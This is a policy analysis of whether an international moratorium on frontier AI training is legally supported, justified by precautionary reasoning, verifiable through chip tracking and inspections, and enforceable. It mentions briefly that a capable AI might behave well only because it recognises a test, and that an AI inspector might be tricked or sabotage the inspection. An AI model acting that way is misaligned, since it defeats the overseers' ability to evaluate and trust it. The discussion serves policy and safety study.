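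A moratorium is cost-effective in the sense of Principle 15 only if no cheaper measure would give the same protection. Druzin and colleagues stress that this differs from asking whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks. Governments that believe licensing or testing would work can reasonably argue that a moratorium is neither cost-effective nor proportionate under the Commission's test. MIRI would reply that nobody knows how to make licensing safe. Whether a moratorium meets these legal tests would then depend on the same technical disagreement that already divides supporters and opponents of a treaty.

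The burden of proof is the greatest legal obstacle to a prohibition that lasts until developers show their systems are safe. Ahead of the 2024 Seoul summit, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, proposed such a rule in its *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, which asked states to prohibit AI agents that pursue complex long-term strategies "until proven safe". The 2025 superintelligence statement follows the same logic, as does Wingspread. In *Pulp Mills*, a 2010 case between Argentina and Uruguay, the ICJ refused to treat precaution as reversing the burden of proof under their treaty. Druzin and colleagues think AI developers should carry the burden but concede that this reading of the principle lacks sufficient international support.

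### The right to life as another route

Druzin and colleagues try to avoid some of these problems by turning to human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life, and the UN committee that monitors the covenant expects states to guard against "reasonably foreseeable threats" from private companies as well as their own officials, even if the threats are not imminent. In 2022 the committee considered a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders about harm that rising seas might do in 10 to 15 years.

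That case is weaker support than it first appears, because a majority of the committee found that Australia had not violated the islanders' right to life. The committee's explicit endorsements of precaution also mainly concern environmental threats. The United States is a party to the Covenant, but China signed it in 1998 and never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life also binds China as customary law, though this does not settle how much precaution the right requires.

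Even if the argument succeeded, it would probably lead to regulation before a moratorium. Under the cited case law, a state must set up a legal framework for dangerous activities, including licensing and supervision, but has some freedom to choose the means. A government that licensed frontier AI and inspected its developers could claim to have met its duty while training continued.

### What the principle can do for a treaty

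No binding version of the precautionary principle requires states to adopt a moratorium. *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle to Deep Sea Minerals Mining*, a regional guide for Pacific governments, describes precautionary measures ranging from careful monitoring to a moratorium, depending on how much harm and uncertainty people find acceptable. The only AI treaty provision that mentions a moratorium, Article 16(4) of the Council of Europe's AI convention, also leaves the choice to governments. Under the convention, which opened for signature in 2024, each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it could then decide against a ban. The provision applies to uses of AI, not the training of larger models.

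Governments have also shown little sign so far that they feel bound to stop. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from US states, found that policymakers treated AI as unavoidable and looked for ways to manage its risks, but hardly considered slowing or refusing it. These reports are little evidence of what the federal government believes international law requires, but they fall far short of the practice needed to make a precautionary halt customary international law.

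The law gives more support to negotiations. In its advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ said that states are not obliged to conclude treaties but must make "good faith efforts" towards collective action and consider whether their existing agreements still serve their purpose. If the same duty applied to AI, the United States and China could reject a particular draft treaty but could not refuse to discuss the risk. The ICJ could rarely force them to comply, because it can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither country accepts it in general. The General Assembly could instead request an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change. It would not be binding, but smaller countries could use it to press both governments to negotiate.

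Precaution could also help a government defend AI restrictions it had already adopted. If another state challenged them under trade rules, the government could cite respected scientists who disagreed with the majority. After the hormones ruling, however, relying on precaution alone would be unwise. Negotiators would do better to write the restrictions into a treaty and state how they relate to the parties' trade obligations.

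A treaty can reverse the burden of proof because the parties consent to it. Under the 1992 convention on the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report studies showing that this would not harm people or marine life. An AI treaty could require similar evidence from any government that wanted its companies to resume large training runs.

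## Whether precautionary reasoning supports a moratorium

International law leaves governments free to adopt or reject a moratorium, so they have to judge the argument for precaution on its merits. In its everyday form, the argument is that nobody should build something that might kill everyone until people know more about it. Philosophers and economists have tested this kind of reasoning for decades, mostly on pesticides, genetically modified crops and climate change. Several versions favour stopping AI development, but each relies on a premise that opponents can reasonably reject.

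### Harm, evidence and remedy

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, summarise his analysis. A damage condition specifies the kind of harm that calls for precaution. A knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about whether the activity would cause that harm. The third part is a remedy, which can be anything from research into alternatives to a complete ban. The main AI proposals fill in the parts differently:

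| Proposal | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence | A ban on large training runs, possibly for decades |
| Plan A | The same, or one country or company gaining decisive power | AI has reached the level of top human experts | A halt to further advances for about five years |
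| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Loss of control, another malfunction or misuse | Public testers find that a particular model poses an unacceptable risk | A pause for that model |

Few people would deny that extinction is serious enough, but the knowledge condition is more difficult. Manson gives the name "catastrophe principle" to the idea that the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to justify a ban. Manson compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. But God might instead punish those who believe out of self-interest. Similarly, a moratorium might leave humanity defenceless against a plague that better AI would have stopped, so the principle forbids the moratorium as well.

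The usual solution is to ask for more evidence. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that scholars who otherwise disagree about precaution accept that it applies only to threats that are realistic possibilities. But Turner and Hartzell warn that too high a standard would make the principle useless in the uncertain cases it is meant for.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that the threat from AI is realistic because each step towards extinction has precedents. Machines already outperform people at chess and Go, existing models sometimes pursue goals their developers did not intend, and humans have driven other species extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. He suggests estimating the probability of each step and multiplying them. Estimates of 50%, 40% and 25% for the three steps would give a 5% chance of extinction. Raising each estimate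 by half would more than triple the result, to 17%, so the method cannot give a reliable number. But it does make the danger hard to dismiss as fantasy, which is all the knowledge condition requires. Accepting that the threat is realistic does not settle which remedy to choose. Tokson himself uses the argument to support regulation, such as a Californian bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on frontier developers.

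### When every option carries a risk

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of precaution, objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) to strong versions such as the Wingspread Statement. He thinks such a principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both create risks. A government that had to avoid every serious risk could neither continue developing AI nor stop. Continuing might produce a superintelligence that nobody can control. Stopping would delay medical treatments, might drive the work into secret military projects, and could lead to war if countries used force to uphold the ban.

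Sunstein attributes the precautionary principle's appeal to biases in how people think about risk. They feel losses more strongly than equal gains, focus on how bad an outcome would be without asking how likely it is, and overlook the side effects of regulation. A campaigner who talks about extinction but never about patients whose cure a moratorium might delay makes the last mistake. But a 10% chance of extinction would alarm even someone without these biases.

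His objection is also compatible with a moratorium. He accepts that it makes sense to spend a lot to prevent a small chance of disaster, as people do when they buy insurance. A government may therefore conclude that stopping is safer, but only after comparing the dangers of stopping with those of continuing.

### Acting on the worst case

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify when people should focus on the worst possible outcome. The rule he used, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, option A gets you either $100 or shot, while option B gets you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B is the sensible choice.

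As a general rule, maximin is too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option worth either 7 or 6 and another worth either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a much better best case to avoid a slightly worse bad one. Gardiner therefore took three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, added a fourth, and recommended maximin only where all of them hold:

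- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

AI fits the third condition and, if Tokson is right, the fourth. It probably fits the first too. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that people cannot list all the relevant events that frontier AI might cause, let alone give them probabilities. An incomplete list could be a problem for maximin, which requires people to rank the outcomes, but most people would rank extinction at or near the bottom however it came about. Supporters of a moratorium cannot combine this argument with the estimate of a 10% risk. If they trust the estimate, they have a probability to weigh against the benefits, and Gardiner's reason for ignoring probabilities no longer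 applies.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Sunstein objects in *'We simply do not know'* (2024) that removing AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". A supporter of a moratorium can answer that a pause only postpones these gains. This is a good answer for a young person facing a five-year pause, but not for a patient who will die in the third year, and a ban lasting decades would deprive most people now alive of much of the benefit. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. Many people feel this way about extinction, although Bostrom assumes in his model that a long enough life could justify risking it.

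Maximin also requires a guaranteed minimum, which a treaty may not be able to provide. If a secret project could still build a superintelligence, the worst outcome would be extinction with or without the treaty. Maximin would then rank the two options equally, even if the treaty cut the risk from 20% to 1%. Counting that reduction in the treaty's favour requires probabilities, which maximin does not use. Gardiner's argument therefore favours a moratorium only for people who would give up the benefits and who believe that governments could make the treaty almost impossible to break.

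### Fitting the remedy to the threat

The philosopher Daniel Steel offers an answer to Sunstein's objection that does not depend on maximin. In his 2014 book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, he argues that uncertainty should never be a reason for inaction against a serious threat, but that the response must be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. The efficient choice is the least costly precaution that meets this requirement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a government applies these tests by first setting a safety target, then looking for the least demanding standard of evidence that does not also rule out the remedy.

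Suppose the target is to avoid any catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity, and the standard of evidence is a credible account of how it could happen. Uncontrolled superintelligence meets that standard, but so might a war over enforcement, because MIRI's agreement allows strikes on data centres and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. A moratorium enforced by sanctions and chip controls would pass the consistency test more easily, but it would be a weaker deterrent.

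The economic cost of a moratorium is less likely to make it inconsistent. Steel cites estimates that an effective carbon tax would reduce world output by 1% to 3.5% by 2050. He calls the harm from climate change catastrophic but does not consider the cost of the tax catastrophic. By the same reasoning, a pause that left the world 5% poorer would be expensive but not a catastrophe comparable to extinction.

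The efficiency test is harder for a moratorium to pass. Licensing would be less burdensome than a ban, as would pausing one dangerous model at a time. If either met the safety target, it would be preferable under Steel's principle. Whether a moratorium passes the test therefore depends on whether MIRI is right that both alternatives would fail, which precautionary reasoning cannot settle.

Manson, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (*Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*), objected that Steel's approach could count the same harm two or three times. Scientists would lean towards caution when measuring a risk, and regulators would then apply a cautious rule to the scientists' results. AI policy could easily double count in this way. Scher and colleagues already build a safety margin into their training ceiling. If testers also interpreted ambiguous results pessimistically,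 the two margins together could prohibit a model that either alone would allow.

He also complained that Steel leaves words such as "catastrophic" and "irreversible" undefined. Extinction is clear enough, but a treaty that also covered mass unemployment or a severe cyberattack would have to define how much damage counts as catastrophic.

### Risks nobody recovers from

The strongest argument for stopping comes from Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They separate ordinary harm from "ruin", a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who loses everything, for example, has no money left to win it back. They would use the precautionary principle only where ruin could spread through a whole society or across the planet, and weigh costs and benefits everywhere else. Rupert Read gives crossing a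 road as an example of a risk that does not spread, because even in the worst case, the car that hits you harms only you (Read, in *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty*).

The first precautionary argument is that small risks of ruin add up. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 risk once will probably be fine, but someone who takes it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin. If every new frontier model carried a 1% chance of extinction, the total risk would pass 50% at the sixty-ninth model. This is a good answer to a company that defends each release separately, but it assumes that the risk per model stays about the same. If safety research halved that risk with each new model, the total would never exceed 2%.

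They also argue that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives an infinite expected harm, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. By this reasoning, people should stop building AI for as long as any chance of extinction remains, even one in a billion.

A moratorium would not remove the risk of extinction, because a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a breakout from the treaty could still happen. If both options have an infinite expected loss, comparing those losses cannot show which is better. A natural alternative is to choose whichever option makes ruin less likely. That could well be a moratorium, but people would need to estimate the risks of both options, as Sunstein wanted.

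Taleb and his colleagues focused mainly on whether a danger is local or global. They allowed ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power because an accident would stay fairly local and scientists understand radiation well. They wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and breed with wild plants. By this reasoning, a superintelligence that could copy itself across the internet would be a global danger like the crops, while a model that reads hospital scans would not. This gives some support to a rule that applies only to the largest general-purpose training runs.

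Sunstein wrote in 2024 that the example of genetically modified crops looked "badly out of date". Taleb and colleagues would reply that years without a disaster do not rule out a risk of ruin, because ruin can happen only once. That is true, but it leaves critics with few ways to show that Taleb and colleagues have misclassified a danger.

### What people can learn by waiting

Economists have a more modest argument for delay. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. If people might learn more about the land's value later, leaving it undeveloped for now has an extra benefit, because they can still decide either way. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value, or option value.

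Suppose a new AI system would bring a gain of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 500 if it is not, and the chance that it is unsafe is 10%. Proceeding now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

Developers could instead wait while researchers investigate. Waiting costs 5, and r is the probability that the researchers find out the truth. If they do, developers will proceed only if the system is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 on average. If the researchers learn nothing, the developers will go ahead anyway and can expect 40. The value of waiting is therefore

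90r + 40(1 − r) − 5 = 35 + 50r

This is more than 40 only if r is above 10%. If the loss from waiting were 30, r would have to be above 60%, and if it were more than 50, waiting would be worse than not waiting even if the researchers were certain to succeed.

The case for a pause therefore rests on what people learn during it. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* says that if nobody can resolve the ignorance, there is "nothing to be gained by delay". A longer pause usually raises both r and the cost, so an extra year is worthwhile only if researchers are likely to learn enough to justify the added cost.

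A high enough risk changes this. In the example, proceeding breaks even when the chance that the system is unsafe is one in six. Above that, developers should hold back even if the research has no hope of success. At 20%, proceeding would lose 20 on average. This is closer to how MIRI sees the problem, and it explains why its researchers would keep a ban in place however slowly the science went. Governments might not need an exact probability to choose between going ahead and a permanent ban if every credible estimate falls on the same side of one in six. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis, but it fails when estimates fall on both sides, as they probably do for AI.

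The case for waiting also depends heavily on how people learn. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the land whether or not anyone built on it. Botanists can study the medicinal plants in a forest without cutting it down, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea. If people can learn only by developing, the case for some development becomes stronger.

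Supporters of an early stop and supporters of a late one disagree about which of these situations AI resembles. Even if Plan A is right that researchers need more capable systems, Fisher and Hanemann would ask how much development is necessary. Drilling a few exploratory wells may reveal as much as developing the whole oil field. A few supervised training runs might teach researchers most of what they need while the general moratorium stayed in force.

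Arrow and Fisher did not think that people should always avoid irreversible actions. Waiting can also do permanent harm. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they can't get back, but allow warming they can't reverse. For AI, the cost of waiting includes the deaths that Bostrom counts, and it would be far above 5 if AI could soon cure most diseases.

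### Who has to prove what

Supporters of a moratorium often want developers to prove that their systems are safe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, developers would have to prove safety only to a chosen standard, just as opponents would otherwise have to prove harm to a chosen standard. It says critics are mistaken when they take precaution to require absolute certainty, which would stop all progress. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper that questions whether general intelligence helps a species survive, also asks developers to show only that the risks are "manageable". It treats precaution as a rule about the burden of proof, "not an absolute prohibition". But a rule that makes development wait for a proof nobody can supply would still prohibit it in practice.

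The best argument for shifting the burden of proof to developers is that a company that needs permission to proceed has a reason to investigate harm, which it would rather not find if it may proceed until someone proves it. This argument depends little on how dangerous AI is. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri proposes sharing the burden. People who want regulation would first have to offer some evidence of serious harm, and the developer would then have to provide information about its product. For AI, a worrying result in a government test could serve as that initial evidence.

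Max Tegmark compares the regulation he wants to the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies prove that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, a recorded debate on banning superintelligence, the policy writer Dean Ball replies that he doubts the big developers would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. His answer assumes the developers would notice the danger. It also covers only release, but a system that escaped control could do damage during training or internal use.

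The comparison with medicines also has a weakness. Bronwyn Howell, who studies technology regulation, points out in her interview *Regulating AI* for the American Enterprise Institute that drug testers have a good idea of what counts as a safe dose. With AI, nobody knows all the harms to test for, and a regulator might block beneficial uses. Drug companies can also start by giving a small dose to a few volunteers. There may be no equivalent for a system that could escape control, and under MIRI's ceiling a developer could not build the system to test it.

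Ordinary testing could not show that a model meets a very strict safety standard. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without a single failure. Those trials would have to resemble real use, and a capable system might behave well only because it recognised the test. Taleb and his colleagues ask for "scientific near-certainty" of safety, but also argue that experiments cannot reveal every way a complex system might fail. Applying both views to AI would come close to a permanent ban.

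A mathematical proof might do better. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a research programme in which scientists would extract the algorithm from a model's weights and have a computer check a proof that it meets stated safety requirements. Researchers would need to understand large models much better than they do now, and to define harm precisely enough to prove that a system will not cause it. Even then, some governments might not accept the result, because they worry more about mass unemployment than about AI escaping control, or because they tolerate less risk than the experts who judged the evidence.

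An easier standard would require a developer to show that building its system would be safer than waiting. This fits Sunstein's demand to compare the risks of every option, but it works badly in a race, because two companies could each meet the standard by pointing to the danger that the other would build such a system first.

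## Verifying and enforcing a moratorium

Under most of the proposed treaties, inspectors would have to find out where AI chips are, what their owners use them for, and whether anyone is doing forbidden research. Chips are the easiest to check because they are physical objects that use a lot of power and come from very few factories. It is hardest to check for forbidden research, because one person with a small rack of machines can test an idea that later improves large models.

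### Finding the chips

MIRI and Plan A both propose tracking new chips from the factory, which would be fairly simple. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect tracking to work for some years, because nobody could yet build a secret factory for such chips. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

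Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips, or 5%, unaccounted for. Plan A estimates that only 1.5% would stay hidden. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch has identified the buildings that house 15% of them, although it looked only for large sites.

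Under a treaty, owners would first declare their chips. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, check the identity of a random sample of chips, and set up cameras and guarded exits so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this almost immediately if they were willing to admit inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

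Satellites can help find undeclared sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, roughly as much as 10,000 homes, and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one test, a classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding sites this small. Even a large, steady load might belong to a factory or a cryptocurrency mine.

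These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide sites. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could secretly run sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Their lower figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely more on tracking chips than on searching for secret buildings. If inspectors accounted for every new chip, a hidden stock could not grow, and its owner would have only ageing hardware.

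Chips could also help prove where they are. Servers at known locations would send a chip a signal and time its response. A response within 10 milliseconds would mean that the chip was at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This would reveal only a rough location, so it would be less intrusive than a visit. But each chip would need a secret digital key to identify itself, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device respond in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a determined government.

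### Checking what the chips do

The surest way to show that chips are not training a forbidden model is to switch them off. Inspectors can use cameras and power meters to confirm that the chips are off, but the owners could not use them for other work. Most research is therefore on ways to let companies run existing models while preventing large training runs.

One method is to limit the connections between chips. During a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas a much smaller group can answer users' questions on its own and send out only text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups, without having to see any code. However, the limits might also block permitted work with images or video, and engineers are getting better at training over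 slow connections.

Inspectors could also rerun randomly chosen segments of each training run and compare the results with detailed records kept by the operator. If the records for 5% of the segments were false, a check of 100 segments would miss all the false ones less than 1% of the time. Inspectors would do this in a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart think could take one to six years to set up.

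The operator would then have to account for the remaining time. A site with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors had verified 700,000 of them, the other 20,000 would allow about 7 × 10^22 operations, at the rate assumed in MIRI's calculations. That is less than a tenth of MIRI's ceiling, but the same gap every month would provide enough computation for a forbidden run in 14 months.

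A third approach is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could record the chip's work or block certain uses, and an international body could update its rules remotely. Each government would need to be sure that the other had not built a backdoor into the processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, which would avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust.

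Scher and Thiergart roughly estimate how soon such methods could be ready. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means some invention is needed, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. The estimates include the time needed to put a method into use.

| Method | Readiness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | High, under 1 year | Owners' declarations |
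| Satellite images | High, under 1 year | None |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | High, under 1 year | Varies |
| Guarded exits at data centres | High, under 2 years | Permanent equipment on site |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High, 1–2 years | Visits and cameras, no code |
| Timed signals to locate chips | High, 2–4 years | A secure key in each chip |
| Inspectors reading code | Medium, 1–2 years | Companies' most valuable secrets |
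| Rerunning parts of the work | Medium, 1–5 years | Full training records, in a trusted site |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Medium, 2–5 years | Physical access to fit it |

These estimates, most of them made with low confidence, assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Without it, everything would take longer. Governments would probably combine several methods, so that a violator would have to defeat more than one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes layers of checks on chips, the equipment around them and staff.

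### Looking for forbidden research

In his 2025 talk on MIRI's plan, Scher called verifying its research ban one of the plan's weak points. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Peter Barnett's study of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. MIRI's agreement would let people keep the equivalent of 16 without registering them, so the researchers could have done this work on machines that no inspector would visit.

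A large training run can't be hidden in this way, since it needs thousands of chips for days or weeks. Researchers who want to push the frontier must eventually test their ideas on more chips too, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models. They also gain little from a discovery until they use it in a large run. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors check the code of training runs on declared chips for unpublished methods. This would keep a secret project from using the world's largest data centres, though it could still train models in data centres of its own.

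He lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects, and governments could start using both quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could add asylum for informants and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as they may interview staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That convention also lets them inspect any site at short notice, but no country has ever requested such an inspection.

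Known AI companies would face much closer supervision. Auditors could work there full time, as American inspectors have done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read the companies' code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Before relying on it, governments would need to know that nobody could trick it and that it would not sabotage the inspection.

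Scher guesses that criminalizing this research would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of the present level, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate is more plausible for companies and academics than for a government that has decided to cheat.

Many of these checks depend on people who might report a secret project. As AI systems take over the research, a secret project will need a smaller staff, so fewer people could report it. Eventually it might need only chips and a copy of a capable model. A research ban would therefore be easier to verify if governments adopted it before AI could do most of the work.

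Like the network taps in Plan A, some of these tools could help a government suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Scher acknowledges this danger and notes that whistleblower schemes are far less intrusive than most alternatives.

### How much certainty START required

No inspection system catches every violation, so negotiators have to decide which ones they can tolerate missing. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this decision with START, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991) lists twelve types of on-site inspection and exhibition, along with data exchanges and permanent monitoring at missile assembly plants.

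The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), written for the US Congress, distinguishes collecting this information from judging whether an activity breaks the treaty and from deciding how to respond. A government might ask for an explanation of an ambiguous photograph but respond more forcefully to a confirmed violation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the judgement about compliance is essentially political because the evidence usually leaves some doubt.

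The United States considered a treaty "effectively verifiable" if the country could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and cancel out the threat. The Reagan administration also wanted to catch smaller violations that called for a political response. *Verifying START*, an Arms Control Association article, argued that only large-scale cheating would matter militarily, because each country would keep enough weapons to retaliate. A few hidden missiles would have changed very little when each side was allowed a nominal 6,000 warheads.

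MIRI's researchers think a single secret AI project could be fatal, so they cannot accept the margin of error that START allowed. There would also be very little time to catch one. At the rate they assume, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably spot, would pass their training ceiling in 28 hours. The same site would need more than three years to reach 10^27 operations, the limit in two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

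Present methods could therefore give fairly high assurance against very large training runs, especially at declared sites, where inspectors could shut the chips down if they had doubts. They would give much less assurance that nobody was secretly training a model just above MIRI's ceiling, and very little that nobody was testing new algorithms. A government might reasonably accept these limits if it thought dangerous systems still required very large runs.

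START also shows that confidence can grow with time. When the treaty began, American officials did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had already built, and they worried that some might be hidden. After 15 years of inspections, that worry had faded, partly because any hidden missiles would have been old and poorly maintained. Hidden AI chips would also age, but better algorithms could make them more useful each year.

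### When inspection is itself a danger

A country that means to keep the treaty can still have good reasons to refuse inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspectors who can see whether a country is arming will often learn other things, such as where its defences are weak. In their model, an agreement requires monitoring that is thorough enough to deter cheating but does not reveal so much that the other side would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

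Suppose inspections would need at least a 70% chance of detecting cheating to deter a government, but any with more than a 50% chance would dangerously expose its armed forces. No level of inspection would then satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, a deal would always be possible, even over a weapon that gave a decisive advantage, because a country could safely accept as much inspection as its rival needed.

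Their clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. As a result, the inspections could not convince the outside world that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain also resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. However, the great powers agreed in the Washington Naval Treaty to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspectors. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for monitoring large data centres than for monitoring research.

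Inspections could expose secrets, including AI companies' code and model weights. Scher and Thiergart expect that the code and weights could become as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. If Coe and Vaynman's argument is right, inspections should be easiest to accept while commercial companies own the data centres and keep few military secrets there. If governments took over the leading AI projects, both sides would have more to hide. Verification methods that give inspectors only a yes-or-no answer could reduce this problem, but most are among the least developed.

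Governments do sometimes take the risk. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead rivals to accept an agreement with intensive inspections even though they expect deception.

### Answering a violation

A country that caught its rival cheating on START could have built more missiles to restore the balance. Under an AI moratorium, the equivalent response would be to resume training, which would restart the race. The parties therefore need ways to stop a violator without resuming training themselves.

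Those enforcing a moratorium could cut the power at a declared site. They could also require each chip to have an operating licence that expires unless an international authority renews it. Scher and Thiergart think software updates could add such licences to existing chips in one to three years, but a government with physical access to the chips could probably disable the licences unless the chips were monitored by cameras. Neither measure would affect a secret site.

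If a country broke the moratorium, sanctions and a refusal to sell it chips would affect the whole country. They would be costly for a government that depends on imports, and the threat of them might deter it from cheating. But the chips it already had would keep working, and a training run that takes days could finish long before sanctions had any effect.

MIRI's draft and Plan A both allow for force, which could be faster. But an attacker has to know where the target is, and a secret site is one that inspectors haven't found. The threat of force also makes Coe and Vaynman's problem worse. A register of data centres would also serve as a list of targets, so even a government that intended to comply would have a reason to keep some chips off it.

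These measures mainly target states, but private companies do most AI development. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, suggests learning from the International Criminal Court (ICC), which prosecutes individuals for crimes such as genocide. The court steps in only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to act. An AI enforcement body could likewise leave most cases to national regulators. Like the ICC, it would need member states to help with investigations, since a company's managers, engineers and data centres may be in different countries. Pearce also wants to stop companies from breaking the rules in one country and selling the results in another.

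He concedes that the ICC tries people, not companies, and that governments are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court. The ICC has no police force of its own, and neither the United States nor China has joined it. The court's methods would be more useful against a company whose government wanted to keep the treaty than against either of those governments.

A government may also detect a violation and do nothing. The Congressional Research Service reports that many Cold War analysts expected the United States to lack the means or the will to respond to Soviet cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington still tends to overlook violations to protect negotiations. A government could put off an accusation over AI even more easily, because the evidence might be an unexplained power load or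 one engineer's testimony.

Expiring licences have an advantage here, since the chips would stop working if officials hesitated. But a government that had to approve its rival's licences could withhold them during an unrelated dispute, such as one over trade or Taiwan.

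## How long a pause can hold and how much time it yields

A pause gets weaker the longer it lasts. If a treaty only freezes the size of training runs, companies will keep buying chips and researchers will keep finding better methods. Each year it becomes easier to build what the treaty forbids, so a government has less time to respond if a rival starts building it. The extra chips also help developers catch up after the pause ends, so a one-year pause may delay dangerous AI by much less than a year.

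### Chips and better algorithms

AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications*. At that rate, it would grow about 120-fold during a five-year pause. A banned training run that would have taken 100 days at the start of the pause would then take less than a day if the country's stock of chips had grown at the same rate. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand and keep them away from inspectors.

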